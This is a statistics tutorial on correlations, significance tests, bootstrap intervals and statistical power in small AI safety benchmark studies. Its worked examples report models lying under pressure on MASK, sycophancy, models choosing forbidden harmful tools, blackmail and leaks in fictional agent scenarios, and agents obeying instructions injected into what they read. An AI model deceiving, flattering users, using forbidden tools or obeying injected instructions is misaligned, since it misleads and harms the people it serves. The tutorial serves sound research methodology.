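# Hypothesis testing in small AI safety studies: weak correlations and inconclusive results

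## What does a correlation across AI models measure?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, and much of it relies on test scores. Researchers run many AI models through the same benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks score capability, which is general skill at tasks such as mathematics, reading and programming. Others score a safety property, such as honesty or refusal to help with a crime. Once every model has a score of each kind, researchers can check whether the more capable models also tend to be, for example, more honest. A correlation coefficient expresses the relationship between the two scores as a single number. It runs from −1, where one score falls in step as the other rises, through 0, where there is no such tendency, to +1, where the two rise in step.

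A study's model panel is the set of AI models it scores, and n is the number of models in the panel. Panels rarely exceed a few dozen models, so a weak correlation is hard to interpret. It could reflect a slight but real tendency among AI models, or only chance in which models were included. Hypothesis testing is the part of statistics that tries to distinguish these two explanations.

### Why safety researchers correlate scores

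The practice owes much to a worry that gains in general capability will be mislabelled as safety progress. If any stronger model does better on a "safety" benchmark, a developer can train a larger model and announce its higher score as a safety advance. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title as the name for this problem and proposes a way to measure how exposed a benchmark is to it.

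They used 26 chat models of the time, including Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, and 12 capability benchmarks on subjects such as exam questions, school mathematics and common sense. They rescaled every benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1 so that all were on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique for reducing many measurements to a few, to find the weighted sum of the 12 benchmarks on which the models differed most. That sum is a model's capability score. One number can summarize the 12 results because models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on the others, and the sum captured 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results. Finally, they reversed the scores on safety benchmarks where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and computed each benchmark's rank correlation (defined below) with the capability score.

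Ren and colleagues read a high correlation as a sign that the benchmark is probably just measuring capability. They took a low one, which they defined as below 0.40, to mean that it measures something distinct, and a negative one to mean that models get less safe as they get more capable. For comparison, they noted that the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests meant to measure much the same thing, correlate at about 0.82. Across their chat models, the correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks averaged 0.675.

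| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| Discrim-Eval | equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.332 |
| Sycophancy | not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacking hazardous biological knowledge | −0.875 |

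About half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. The correlation also depended on the choice of metric. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across the chat models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while another, the root mean square calibration error, correlated at only 0.201.

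Ren and colleagues warn against preferring safety benchmarks just because they correlate weakly with capability, since a low correlation "does not necessarily speak to the quality of the benchmark". For example, a benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would show a correlation near zero with capability but would measure nothing.

A second limit came up in the discussion under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum summary of the study. A reader pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety work done on them, so the two scores could rise together without either causing the other. One of the study's authors agreed that the correlations do not show a causal link, and added that they depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks. A correlation across models therefore describes how scores lined up among systems that particular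 companies built in a particular period. It does not predict how one model's honesty would change if its developer made it more capable.

The question is still open. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) compares 15 models in a section titled "Safety Does Not Follow Capability". Part of its evidence is that GPT-6.1-sol leads all the other models on capability by 0.54 points but barely beats a much weaker model on avoiding harm.

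### How to compute r

The usual coefficient is the Pearson correlation, and its value in a given panel is called the sample correlation, r. Five imaginary models are enough to show how to calculate it.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Capability minus mean | Safety minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 62 | −20 | −4 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 70 | −10 | 4 | −40 |
| C | 60 | 58 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
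| D | 70 | 74 | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| E | 80 | 66 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Mean capability is 60 and mean safety is 66. A product is positive when a model sits on the same side of both means, as A and D do, and negative when it sits on opposite sides, as B does. The products add up to 120. To remove the units, one divides by the spread of the two scores:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is capability, y is safety, and a bar marks a mean. The squared deviations sum to 1,000 for capability and 160 for safety, so r = 120 / √160,000 = 120 / 400 = 0.30.

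The Spearman correlation, or rank correlation (r_s), applies the same idea to the models' ranks. The five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 4, 1, 5, 3 on safety, where 1 is the lowest. When there are no ties, a shortcut formula gives r_s = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The squared differences sum to 14, so r_s = 1 − 84/120 = 0.30.

The two coefficients agree here only because the scores are evenly spaced. Suppose model C, one of the five models, had scored 18 on safety instead of 58. It was already last, so the ranks don't change and r_s stays at 0.30, but r drops to 0.08.

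That sensitivity is one reason to use ranks. Another is that the relation may be curved. Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and benchmark scores often flatten out as models approach the maximum. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, a paper on medical statistics, has an example in which one variable always rises with the other, but along a curve, and r is only 0.78. The rank correlation in such a case is exactly 1. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, chose rank correlation for this reason when it compared capability benchmarks with one another (the median was 0.73). Pearson's r is the better choice when the relation is roughly a straight line and the distances between scores are meaningful, because ranks discard those distances. Outliers can also affect rank correlations. In the simulations of *What can go wrong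 when observations are not independently and identically distributed*, a single distant outlier inflated r without affecting the rank correlation, but a group of outliers inflated both.

### What a correlation of 0.11 amounts to

Suppose that 30 AI models each have a capability score and a safety score, and that the correlation between the two scores is r = 0.11. This running example is hypothetical but realistic. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models under pressure choose a harmful tool that they have been told not to use. It found a Pearson correlation of about 0.10 between that rate and the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. If anything, the more capable models behaved very slightly worse.

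Squaring a correlation gives r², the share of the variance in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. In the running example, the correlation is 0.11, so r² is 0.0121, or about 1.2%. Predicting each model's safety score from its capability in this way would give a root-mean-square error only about 0.6% smaller than guessing the panel's average every time.

Another way, less abstract, goes back to Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*. Pick two models at random. How often does the more capable one also have the higher safety score? If the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution (each score has a bell curve, and the scatter plot is an oval cloud), the answer depends only on the correlation:

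probability of the same order on both scores = 0.5 + arcsin(r) / π

with the arcsine in radians. The formula comes from another rank measure, Kendall's τ, which is the probability that two models fall in the same order on both scores minus the probability that they fall in opposite orders. For a bivariate normal distribution τ = (2/π) arcsin(r), a result that *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) lists among the standard properties. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the chance of the same order is (1 + τ)/2, which is the expression above.

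For a correlation of 0.11, the formula gives 53.5%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Thirty models form 435 pairs, so at 53.5% about 233 pairs would agree in order and 202 would disagree. A correlation of 0.50 gives 66.7%, and 0.80 gives 79.5%. In the toy table, where r was 0.30, the formula gives 59.7%, and six of the ten pairs agree. If 0.11 were the true correlation across AI models in general, capability would be nearly useless for predicting which of two models is safer.

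### From the panel to AI models in general

That "if" matters because the 0.11 was calculated from 30 particular models. The population correlation, ρ, is the correlation across all the models a claim is about. Researchers don't observe ρ, so they estimate it with r, the correlation among the models they tested. (Many AI papers use ρ for the rank correlation, but here it always means the population value.) When Sehwag and colleagues conclude that capability is "largely decoupled" from the propensity to misbehave, they are using r to make a claim about something like ρ.

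A correlation across a small panel of models can differ greatly from the correlation across a larger one. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two safety scores, one for how well models recognise harmless behaviour in the logs of AI agents and one for how far they hold back from carrying out harmful tasks. The rank correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but +0.02 across 18. Among random draws of seven models from the 18, a quarter gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

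People misread all four of the main terms used to reason from r to ρ. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies, with over 15,000 participants, of how students, researchers and professionals interpret these terms. They found widespread errors in every group, including statisticians.

The **null hypothesis** is the hypothesis under test. In a correlation study, it is usually that ρ is exactly zero. A study that fails to reject it has not shown that there is no relation. In one Australian study in the review, 39% of students made this mistake, reading a non-significant result as "no effect".

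A **p-value** is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions of the test hold. In the running example, if ρ were zero and a great many teams each drew their own 30 models, about 56% of the teams would get an r at least 0.11 away from zero, in either direction, so the p-value is about 0.56. Because the calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, 0.56 is not the probability that capability and safety are unrelated. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, put this misreading first in their list of 25. They also stress the other assumptions, such as that nobody picked the analysis for its result. In a panel of AI models, the most doubtful assumption is that the models are independent observations, because several may come from the same family.

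A hypothetical example shows how much the two probabilities can differ. Suppose researchers test 100 pairs of scores, looking for p-values below 0.05, and ρ is zero for 90 of the pairs. On average, 4.5 of those 90 will have p-values below 0.05 by chance. If the tests also detect half of the ten real correlations, that adds 5. Nearly half of the results with p below 0.05 then come from pairs with no correlation.

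A result is **statistically significant** when its p-value falls below a threshold that the researchers fixed in advance, usually 0.05. A significant result doesn't imply an important effect, though about a third of 418 Spanish academic psychologists in one survey agreed that it does. With 1,000 independent models, an r of 0.11 between capability and safety would be easily significant, but capability would account for only 1.2% of the variance in safety.

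A **confidence interval** is a range of values for ρ around the observed r. A 95% interval contains the values that a test at the 0.05 threshold would not reject, so it is more informative than a single p-value for ρ = 0. For example, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of +0.34 between capability and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training) across 41 models, with an interval from +0.03 to +0.60, which includes both negligible and strong correlations. The "95%" means that if many teams repeated the study and its assumptions held, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. It is a mistake to say that there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this one interval. When researchers gave 562 Dutch students and scientists six false statements about a confidence interval, including that one, only about 2% recognised all six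 as false.

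## Is a correlation of 0.11 across 30 models statistically significant?

A correlation of 0.11 across 30 models is not statistically significant. Its p-value is about 0.56, far above the 0.05 threshold. With 30 models, the correlation would have to be at least about 0.36 in either direction to be significant.

### The t test

The standard test for a Pearson correlation measures how far r lies from zero, in units of its own standard error (roughly, the amount by which r varies by chance from one panel to the next). The standard error is √[(1 − r²)/(n − 2)], so the distance is

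t = r × √[(n − 2) / (1 − r²)]

For the running example, t = 0.11 × √(28 / 0.9879) = 0.59, so the observed correlation is only about 0.6 standard errors from zero.

The p-value depends on how t is distributed when ρ is zero. If the models are independent and the scores follow bell curves, that distribution is Student's t with n − 2 degrees of freedom. (We subtract 2 because fitting a straight line means estimating two numbers, its slope and its height.) With 28 degrees of freedom, about 56% of the distribution lies further from zero than 0.59, so the p-value is about 0.56.

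The same formula also works backwards. With 28 degrees of freedom, 95% of the distribution lies between −2.05 and 2.05, so a significant result needs a t of at least 2.05 in size. Solving for r gives the critical value:

critical |r| = 2.05 / √(2.05² + 28) = 0.36

A reader who knows only r and n can therefore check any published Pearson correlation in a minute.

### The interval around 0.11

A confidence interval for r takes slightly more work because r can't go beyond 1. If ρ is 0.8, for instance, a sample correlation has little room to come out too high and plenty of room to come out too low, so its distribution is lopsided. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a transformation that removes most of the lopsidedness:

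z = artanh(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The transformed value z has a nearly normal distribution, with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) whatever ρ is. One computes the confidence interval for z and then converts its endpoints back to correlations.

For the running example, z = artanh(0.11) = 0.110, with a standard error of 1/√27 = 0.192. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range for z from −0.267 to 0.488. The hyperbolic tangent, the inverse of artanh, converts this to an interval for ρ from −0.26 to 0.45. Fisher's z tends to be slightly too large in small samples, and *Underestimation of Pearson's product moment correlation statistic* tests a correction for this that originated with Harold Hotelling. Here the correction lowers z from 0.110 to 0.107 and leaves the interval for ρ unchanged to two decimal places.

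"Not significant" means only that this interval includes zero, and it also includes quite different values. By the formula for pairs of models in the previous section, the more capable of two models would also be the safer one about 65% of the time if ρ were 0.45, and about 42% of the time if ρ were −0.26. The data from the 30 models are therefore consistent with both a useful tendency for capable models to be safer and a modest tendency for them to be less safe. They rule out a very strong relation, such as the correlation of 0.8 that some safety benchmarks have with capability. But the correlation could still be above or below 0.40, the limit that *Safetywashing* uses for a low one.

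Two studies with the same p-value can also support very different conclusions. If a study of 320 models found r = 0.033, its p-value would again be 0.56, but its interval would run from −0.08 to 0.14. That would show that any linear relation is weak, which the study of 30 models does not show.

The next table keeps r at 0.11 and changes only the number of models.

| Models (n) | p-value | 95% interval for ρ | Critical \|r\| |
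|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | −0.56 to 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.64 | −0.35 to 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.56 | −0.26 to 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.45 | −0.17 to 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.28 | −0.09 to 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 320 | 0.049 | 0.00 to 0.22 | 0.11 |

At around 320 models the critical value drops just below 0.11, the lower end of the interval creeps above zero, and the same correlation becomes significant. (In a real study r would of course move as researchers added models. How large a panel one should plan for is a question of power, which the next section takes up.)

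Published panels are often small, nearer the top of the table than the bottom. Sehwag and colleagues called capability "largely decoupled" from misbehaviour based on a correlation of about 0.10 across only 12 models, and they gave no p-value or interval for it. Fisher's z-transformation gives a 95% interval of −0.50 to 0.64, which is far too wide to support "decoupled". Their paper is inconsistent about whether the 0.10 is a correlation with misbehaviour or with safety, but this hardly matters because the interval includes sizeable correlations in both directions.

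*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tested 12 models. It scored their hazardous knowledge of chemistry and biology, their resistance to manipulation over several turns of conversation, and how usable their harmful answers were when they did comply. The correlations among the three scores ranged from 0.326 to 0.557. With 12 models the critical value is about 0.58, so none of them is significant by this test. Jin and colleagues read the values as evidence that the three scores measure distinct things, but add that they did not test for statistical independence. That caution is warranted because the interval around the lowest correlation, 0.326, runs from roughly −0.30 to 0.76, and two scores correlated at 0.76 would overlap a good deal.

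### Permutation tests

The t test depends on a formula, and the formula assumes roughly bell-shaped scores. Benchmark scores often aren't like that. Half the models may sit near the maximum, or one may fall far below the rest. A permutation test replaces the formula with counting. If capability and safety are unrelated, any model's safety score might just as well have gone to any other model, so every way of matching up the two columns of scores was equally likely. The procedure follows from that:

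1. Compute r for the real panel.
2. Leave the capability scores where they are and shuffle the safety scores among the models.
3. Compute r again for the shuffled panel.
4. Repeat for every possible order, or for many random ones.
5. The p-value is the share of orders in which r is at least as far from zero as it was in the real panel.

For the five imaginary models of the previous section, where r = 0.30, we can check all 120 possible orders of the scores. In 41 of them r is 0.30 or more, and in another 41 it is −0.30 or less, so p = 82/120 = 0.68. The t test gives 0.62 for the same data. Thirty models have about 2.7 × 10³² orders, so researchers take a random sample. Wang and colleagues, for example, used 99,999 shuffles for their main tests. With 30 models and well-behaved scores, the p-value should be close to the t test's.

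With fewer than about ten models, the usual formula and permutation can give noticeably different p-values. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models to forecast quantities that grow ever faster and may then suddenly change course, such as epidemic case counts. More capable models tended to make worse forecasts. The rank correlation was −0.80 among ten OpenAI models and −0.82 among five Anthropic models. For the OpenAI models, the usual formula gives a p-value of 0.005 and permutation gives 0.008. For the Anthropic models, the corresponding p-values are 0.09 and 0.13.

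They also point out that an exact two-sided p-value can never be lower than 2/n!, since a perfect ordering and its reverse are two of the n! possible orders. For five models that minimum is 2/120, or about 0.017. They then call Anthropic's p-value of 0.13 the "natural floor" for five models, which contradicts their own formula. A more consistent ordering of the same five models could have been significant.

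The gap is larger in a study by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*. They compared a measure of refusal taken from a model's internal activity with how often the model actually resisted harmful requests, using six models from each of three families. The Llama and Qwen families each had a rank correlation of 0.943, with a reported p-value of 0.0048 from the t formula. Of the 720 possible orderings of six models, 12 give a correlation at least as extreme, so the exact p-value is 0.017. For the Gemma family, the rank correlation was 0.771, and the exact p-value is 0.10 rather than the reported 0.07. The exact values don't change which results are significant at the 0.05 level, but 0.0048 overstates the strength of the evidence from six models.

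*Evaluation of statistical approaches for association testing in noisy drug screening data* recommends permutation tests as the default for correlations, after simulations in which formula-based tests produced too many false positives when the significance threshold was very strict.

However, shuffling tests whether the two scores are independent, and *A robust permutation test for the concordance correlation coefficient* explains that independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. If weak models all have middling safety scores while capable models are either very safe or very unsafe, the correlation could be exactly zero even though the scores are clearly related. An ordinary permutation test could then reject the null hypothesis of zero correlation too often. Studentizing the correlation, which means dividing it by an estimate of its standard error in every shuffle, corrects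 this. In the simulations of *Inferential procedures based on the weighted Pearson correlation coefficient test statistic*, a studentized test built on Fisher's z was the most reliable option in small samples with non-normal scores, whereas a large-sample formula gave too many false positives below about 50 observations.

### The bootstrap over models

A permutation test produces a p-value but no interval. The bootstrap produces an interval, again without assuming bell curves. It treats the panel as a stand-in for the wider population of models and draws new panels from it:

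1. Pick 30 models at random from the 30 in the panel, putting each one back before the next pick. Each model keeps its own pair of scores.
2. Compute r for this new panel. Some models will be in it two or three times, and on average about 11 of the 30 will be missing.
3. Repeat 10,000 times and sort the results.
4. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is the 95% interval.

Shuffling breaks the pairing between each model's two scores, so it shows what correlations chance alone produces. The bootstrap keeps the scores paired and shows how much r depends on which models happened to be in the panel. For that reason, Wang and colleagues don't treat the share of bootstrap correlations with the opposite sign from the observed r as a p-value.

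Across 28 models, Merrill and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.42 between capability and the quality of long-range forecasts in a simulated strategy game, with a bootstrap interval from −0.72 to −0.02. They note that resampling doesn't add models. A tiny panel gives the bootstrap very little data to resample. For Huang and colleagues' six Gemma models, for example, the interval ran from 0.00 to 1.00.

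A bootstrap interval also depends on what one resamples. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) correlated models' size and capability with the harmful behaviour that emerged when they learned by trial and reward. Its bootstrap drew one training run at random for each model and kept the list of models fixed. The resulting intervals for size and capability excluded zero in all three training environments, but they covered only the variation between runs, not the variation between sets of models. When the researchers left out one model at a time, the correlation with size in one environment fell as low as 0.12, largely because of a single 13-billion-parameter Llama model.

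Recomputing the correlation with each model left out in turn is an easy check for any small study. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) reports a correlation that holds up, with r = 0.55 across 24 models between a model's size and how well its internal activity matched activity in one network of the human brain. When any one model was left out, r stayed between 0.45 and 0.61. The rank correlation was 0.65, and a refined form of the bootstrap gave an interval from 0.24 to 0.77.

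All these methods, including the ordinary bootstrap, treat the models as independent. One way to relax that assumption is to resample whole developers instead of individual models. This relates to the question of how many independent observations a panel contains.

### One-sided tests

The tests so far have counted large correlations in both directions. If the hypothesis is that more capable models are safer, only positive correlations support it, and a one-sided test counts only those. Using one halves the p-value for the running example to 0.28 and lowers the critical value for 30 models from 0.36 to 0.31.

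A team that picks the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the data has a false positive rate of 10% when it reports 5%. Suppose a team finds r = 0.33 with 30 models. The two-sided p-value is about 0.08. If the team now says it expected a positive correlation all along, it can report a one-sided p-value of about 0.04 and call the result significant. But if it had found r = −0.33, it could have said it expected a negative correlation and reported the same p-value.

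A one-sided test is valid only if the direction is chosen before the data are collected. *IatroBench* (2026), which measures the medical information that language models leave out, registered in advance the prediction that models with more intensive safety training would show a larger gap between their answers to lay people and to physicians. The rank correlation across five models was 0.10, with a one-sided p-value of 0.475. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, 57 give a rank correlation of at least 0.10, and 57/120 = 0.475. Only five orders give a correlation of at least 0.90, which is the minimum needed for significance at the 0.05 level with five models, even in a one-sided test.

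One-sided tests are also a particular problem in safety research. A team that tests only whether more capable models are safer has no way to report a strong result in the other direction, and such results occur, as with sycophancy in *Safetywashing*. Two-sided tests are therefore the better default.

### Honesty, capability and one awkward model

An analysis on the forum LessWrong shows most of these issues in real data. It uses MASK, which *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced to separate honesty from accuracy. MASK establishes what a model believes by questioning it in a neutral setting, then gives it a reason to say something else. A statement under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief.

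The post *Smarter Models Lie Less* correlated the MASK scores of the models on the public leaderboard with their scores on three capability benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions), ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles) and LiveBench (a regularly updated mix of tasks). The models are several generations old, so the example is useful for its method. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

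| Capability benchmark | All data points | Without Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.15 [−0.21, 0.50], n = 28 | 0.32 [−0.05, 0.65], n = 25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0.52 [0.23, 0.70], n = 26 | 0.58 [0.29, 0.75], n = 23 |
| LiveBench | 0.47 [0.15, 0.71], n = 24 | 0.59 [0.26, 0.78], n = 22 |

The correlation with Humanity's Last Exam is similar to the running example in size and interval width, and its p-value is about 0.45. The other two correlations are statistically significant.

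Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied unusually often for a model of its ability. Removing it took away three of the 28 data points in the first row, presumably because the model had several entries. The correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.32, but the interval still included zero.

It is good practice to report the correlation both with and without Gemini, as the post does, rather than only without it. Nobody suggested that Gemini's scores were wrong, and a very capable model that lies a lot is evidence about the relation between capability and honesty. Dropping it because it weakens the correlation would guarantee a stronger correlation. A researcher can fairly exclude a model for a reason unrelated to the result, such as a failed test run, preferably under a rule written in advance.

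Another problem is how the leaderboard scored honesty. It gave each model one minus its rate of lying, so a model that dodged the question did as well as one that told the truth. In a forum post announcing *The MASK Benchmark*, its creators reported correlations in the opposite direction, with larger models somewhat less honest, though the relation weakened under other definitions of honesty. They were confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that larger models are less honest. The two analyses also differ in their models and in how they measure capability, and a p-value can't show which score better measures honesty.

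### A significant and a non-significant correlation

The table doesn't show that honesty is related to ARC-AGI-1 and LiveBench but not to Humanity's Last Exam, because the analysis tested each correlation only against zero, not against the other correlations.

In the simpler case, two teams study different sets of 30 models. One gets a correlation of 0.11, as in the running example, which is far from significant. The other gets 0.40, which is significant, with a p-value of about 0.03. The difference between the Fisher-transformed values is 0.424 − 0.110 = 0.313. Each value has a standard error of 0.192, so the standard error of the difference is √(1/27 + 1/27) = 0.272. The difference is therefore 1.15 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.25, and the two results are quite compatible with a single ρ.

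Two p-values can be far apart even when the estimates behind them don't differ significantly. The statistics blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.2, which most people would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which most would find convincing. These correspond to estimates 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If the estimates come from two identical experiments, the difference between them is only about 1.1 times the standard error of that difference.

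The MASK correlations need a different calculation because they share the same honesty scores and largely the same models. Treating 0.15 and 0.52 as if they came from separate panels gives a p-value of 0.14 for their difference. But when two capability benchmarks rank the models similarly, their correlations with honesty tend to be too high or too low together, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the chance error. The p-value therefore depends on the correlation between Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-1, which the post doesn't report. Assuming 26 shared data points, the p-value would be about 0.10 if the two benchmarks correlate at 0.3, about 0.05 at 0.5, and about 0.01 at 0.7. The difference may well be real, but one non-significant and one significant result can't establish it.

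*Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* calls it "malpractice" to test each correlation separately and compare the outcomes. Free software can test the difference between the correlations directly. One package, described in *cocor*, offers several tests because none is best in all circumstances.

Wang and colleagues used a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the models, computes both correlations from each resample, and records the difference. Across 20 models, capability correlated at +0.60 with success on customer-service tasks and at −0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The difference was −1.00, with an interval from −1.48 to −0.49, so capability clearly related to the two outcomes differently among these models. A similar contrast for one of the safety benchmarks was +0.50, but its interval, from −0.07 to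 +1.14, included zero, and they left it unresolved.

They were equally careful with the correlation of +0.34 between capability and resistance to jailbreaks, whose interval just excluded zero. The correlation was only +0.08 among the first 21 of the 41 models, but the interval for the change between the two panels included zero, so the increase is weak evidence that a relation emerged in newer models.

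## How many models are needed to detect a weak correlation?

Detecting a population correlation of 0.11 takes about 650 models, if "detecting" means getting a significant result in four studies out of five. If the true correlation between capability and safety were 0.11, a study of 30 models would find a significant result only about 9% of the time, and when it did, its estimate would be several times too strong.

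### Power and panel size

Power is the probability that a study finds a significant result when ρ has a given non-zero value. A study of 30 models has 9% power if ρ is 0.11 and about 81% power if ρ is 0.50. Researchers usually aim for 80% power.

The required number of models follows from Fisher's z-transformation. On that scale the estimate has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) around artanh(ρ), and it is significant when it lands more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In any bell curve, 80% of the values lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. For 80% power, then, the centre has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond the 1.96 threshold:

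artanh(ρ) = (1.96 + 0.84) / √(n − 3)

Solving for n gives

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(ρ))² + 3

For a ρ of 0.11, artanh(ρ) is 0.1104. Dividing 2.80 by this gives 25.4, squaring the result gives about 643, and adding 3 gives 646 models. The formula is approximate and assumes independent models with roughly bell-shaped scores.

The number of models needed is roughly proportional to 1/ρ², so halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of models. Detecting a ρ of 0.40 takes 47 models, 0.20 takes 194, and 0.10 takes 783.

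Most safety researchers have the opposite problem: the number of models is fixed by what they can get access to, and they want to know what it can show. The minimum detectable correlation is the smallest ρ that a panel of a given size would detect with 80% power. Turning the formula around gives

minimum detectable ρ = tanh(2.80 / √(n − 3))

which for 30 models is tanh(0.539), or 0.49.

| Models (n) | Minimum detectable correlation | Power if ρ = 0.11 | Power if ρ = 0.50 |
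|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.89 | 6% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 6% | 31% |
| 15 | 0.67 | 7% | 48% |
| 18 | 0.62 | 7% | 57% |
| 27 | 0.52 | 8% | 77% |
| 30 | 0.49 | 9% | 81% |
| 40 | 0.43 | 10% | 92% |
| 79 | 0.31 | 16% | over 99% |
| 100 | 0.28 | 19% | over 99% |
| 320 | 0.16 | 50% | over 99% |
| 650 | 0.11 | 80% | over 99% |

Even if ρ were zero, 5% of studies would get a significant result by chance. A study of ten models has 6% power to detect a ρ of 0.11, so it is hardly more likely to get a significant result when that correlation exists than when ρ is zero.

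The minimum detectable correlation for 30 models, 0.49, is well above the critical value of 0.36, because a study will observe a correlation above the critical value only about half the time if the true correlation equals it. The same applies in the row for 320 models, where an observed r of 0.11 just reaches significance. A team that chose 320 models for that reason would have a 50% chance of missing a true correlation of 0.11.

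Choosing the number of models requires assuming a value of ρ, which nobody knows beforehand. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, argue that the two usual ways of choosing this value tend to produce studies that are too small. Researchers may use the estimate from an earlier study, which is likely to be inflated if that study was small and attracted attention. Or they may use the smallest effect that would matter in practice, which can be larger than the true effect.

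The second choice is still reasonable when the question is whether a relation large enough to matter exists. Suppose a team would stop using a safety benchmark only if its correlation with capability were 0.40 or more. Then 47 models are enough to detect a correlation that would change the decision, and it does no harm that such a panel would usually miss one of 0.11. (Showing that ρ is below 0.40 is a different task, with its own sample sizes.)

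### Exaggerated estimates

Low power also inflates the significant correlations that a small study finds. With 30 models, an estimated correlation must be at least 0.36 in size to be significant. If ρ is 0.11, every significant estimate is more than three times the true size.

If 1,000 teams each tested a separate sample of 30 models from a population with a ρ of 0.11, about 89 would get a significant result. Those 89 correlations would average about 0.43 in absolute value, roughly four times the true value, and about six of them would be negative. If only the significant results were published, dozens of papers would report a moderate positive correlation between capability and safety, and a handful would report that more capable models are less safe.

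Gelman and Carlin call a significant estimate with the wrong sign a Type S error, and an error of magnitude a Type M error. They measure Type M errors with the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. At 80% power the ratio is 1.12 and wrong signs almost never occur. Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and wrong signs below about 10%. For a ρ of 0.11, a panel of 30 models is just under the 10% threshold, so both problems occur. With ten models, about one significant result in five would have the wrong sign.

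Gelman and Carlin's main example shows that a large sample can still be far too small to detect a weak effect. A study of 2,972 Americans found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child, with a p-value of 0.015. Known influences on the sex ratio at birth mostly shift it by between a fraction of a point and about two points. Even if the true difference were a full point, which Gelman and Carlin thought much too generous, a statistically significant result from that study would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and be about eight times too large on average.

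Researchers disagree about whether to calculate these quantities routinely. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a reply to Gelman and Carlin, argues that they are useful for teaching but help little with designing or interpreting a study. In *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors* (2016), Gelman wrote that he recommends the tools to others but would not typically use them himself, because he doesn't want to summarise results by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, since Gelman and Carlin's article urges researchers to do such calculations both before and after collecting data.

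The reply favors reporting the critical effect size, which for a correlation is the critical |r|. This seems right for small panels of AI models, because the exaggeration ratio depends on a guess about ρ. The ratio is about four if ρ is 0.11, but much closer to one if ρ is 0.40. The critical |r| depends only on n, and it shows how large any significant correlation had to be, whatever the value of ρ.

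### Two correlations that faded as the panel grew

Wang and colleagues are one of the few teams to report what happened to a correlation when they added models. Their study is the clearest published case of the problem in AI safety.

The researchers asked whether one safety benchmark for AI agents can substitute for another when a developer chooses between models. They tested up to 22 models, released in 2024 and 2025 by nine organisations, on four benchmarks. In R-Judge, a model labels records of other agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks with several steps and scores how much of each it completes. The researchers measured capability by averaging each model's standardised scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level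 science questions. They ran each model once per benchmark. Some models could not complete some benchmarks, so only 18 had usable scores on all three of R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

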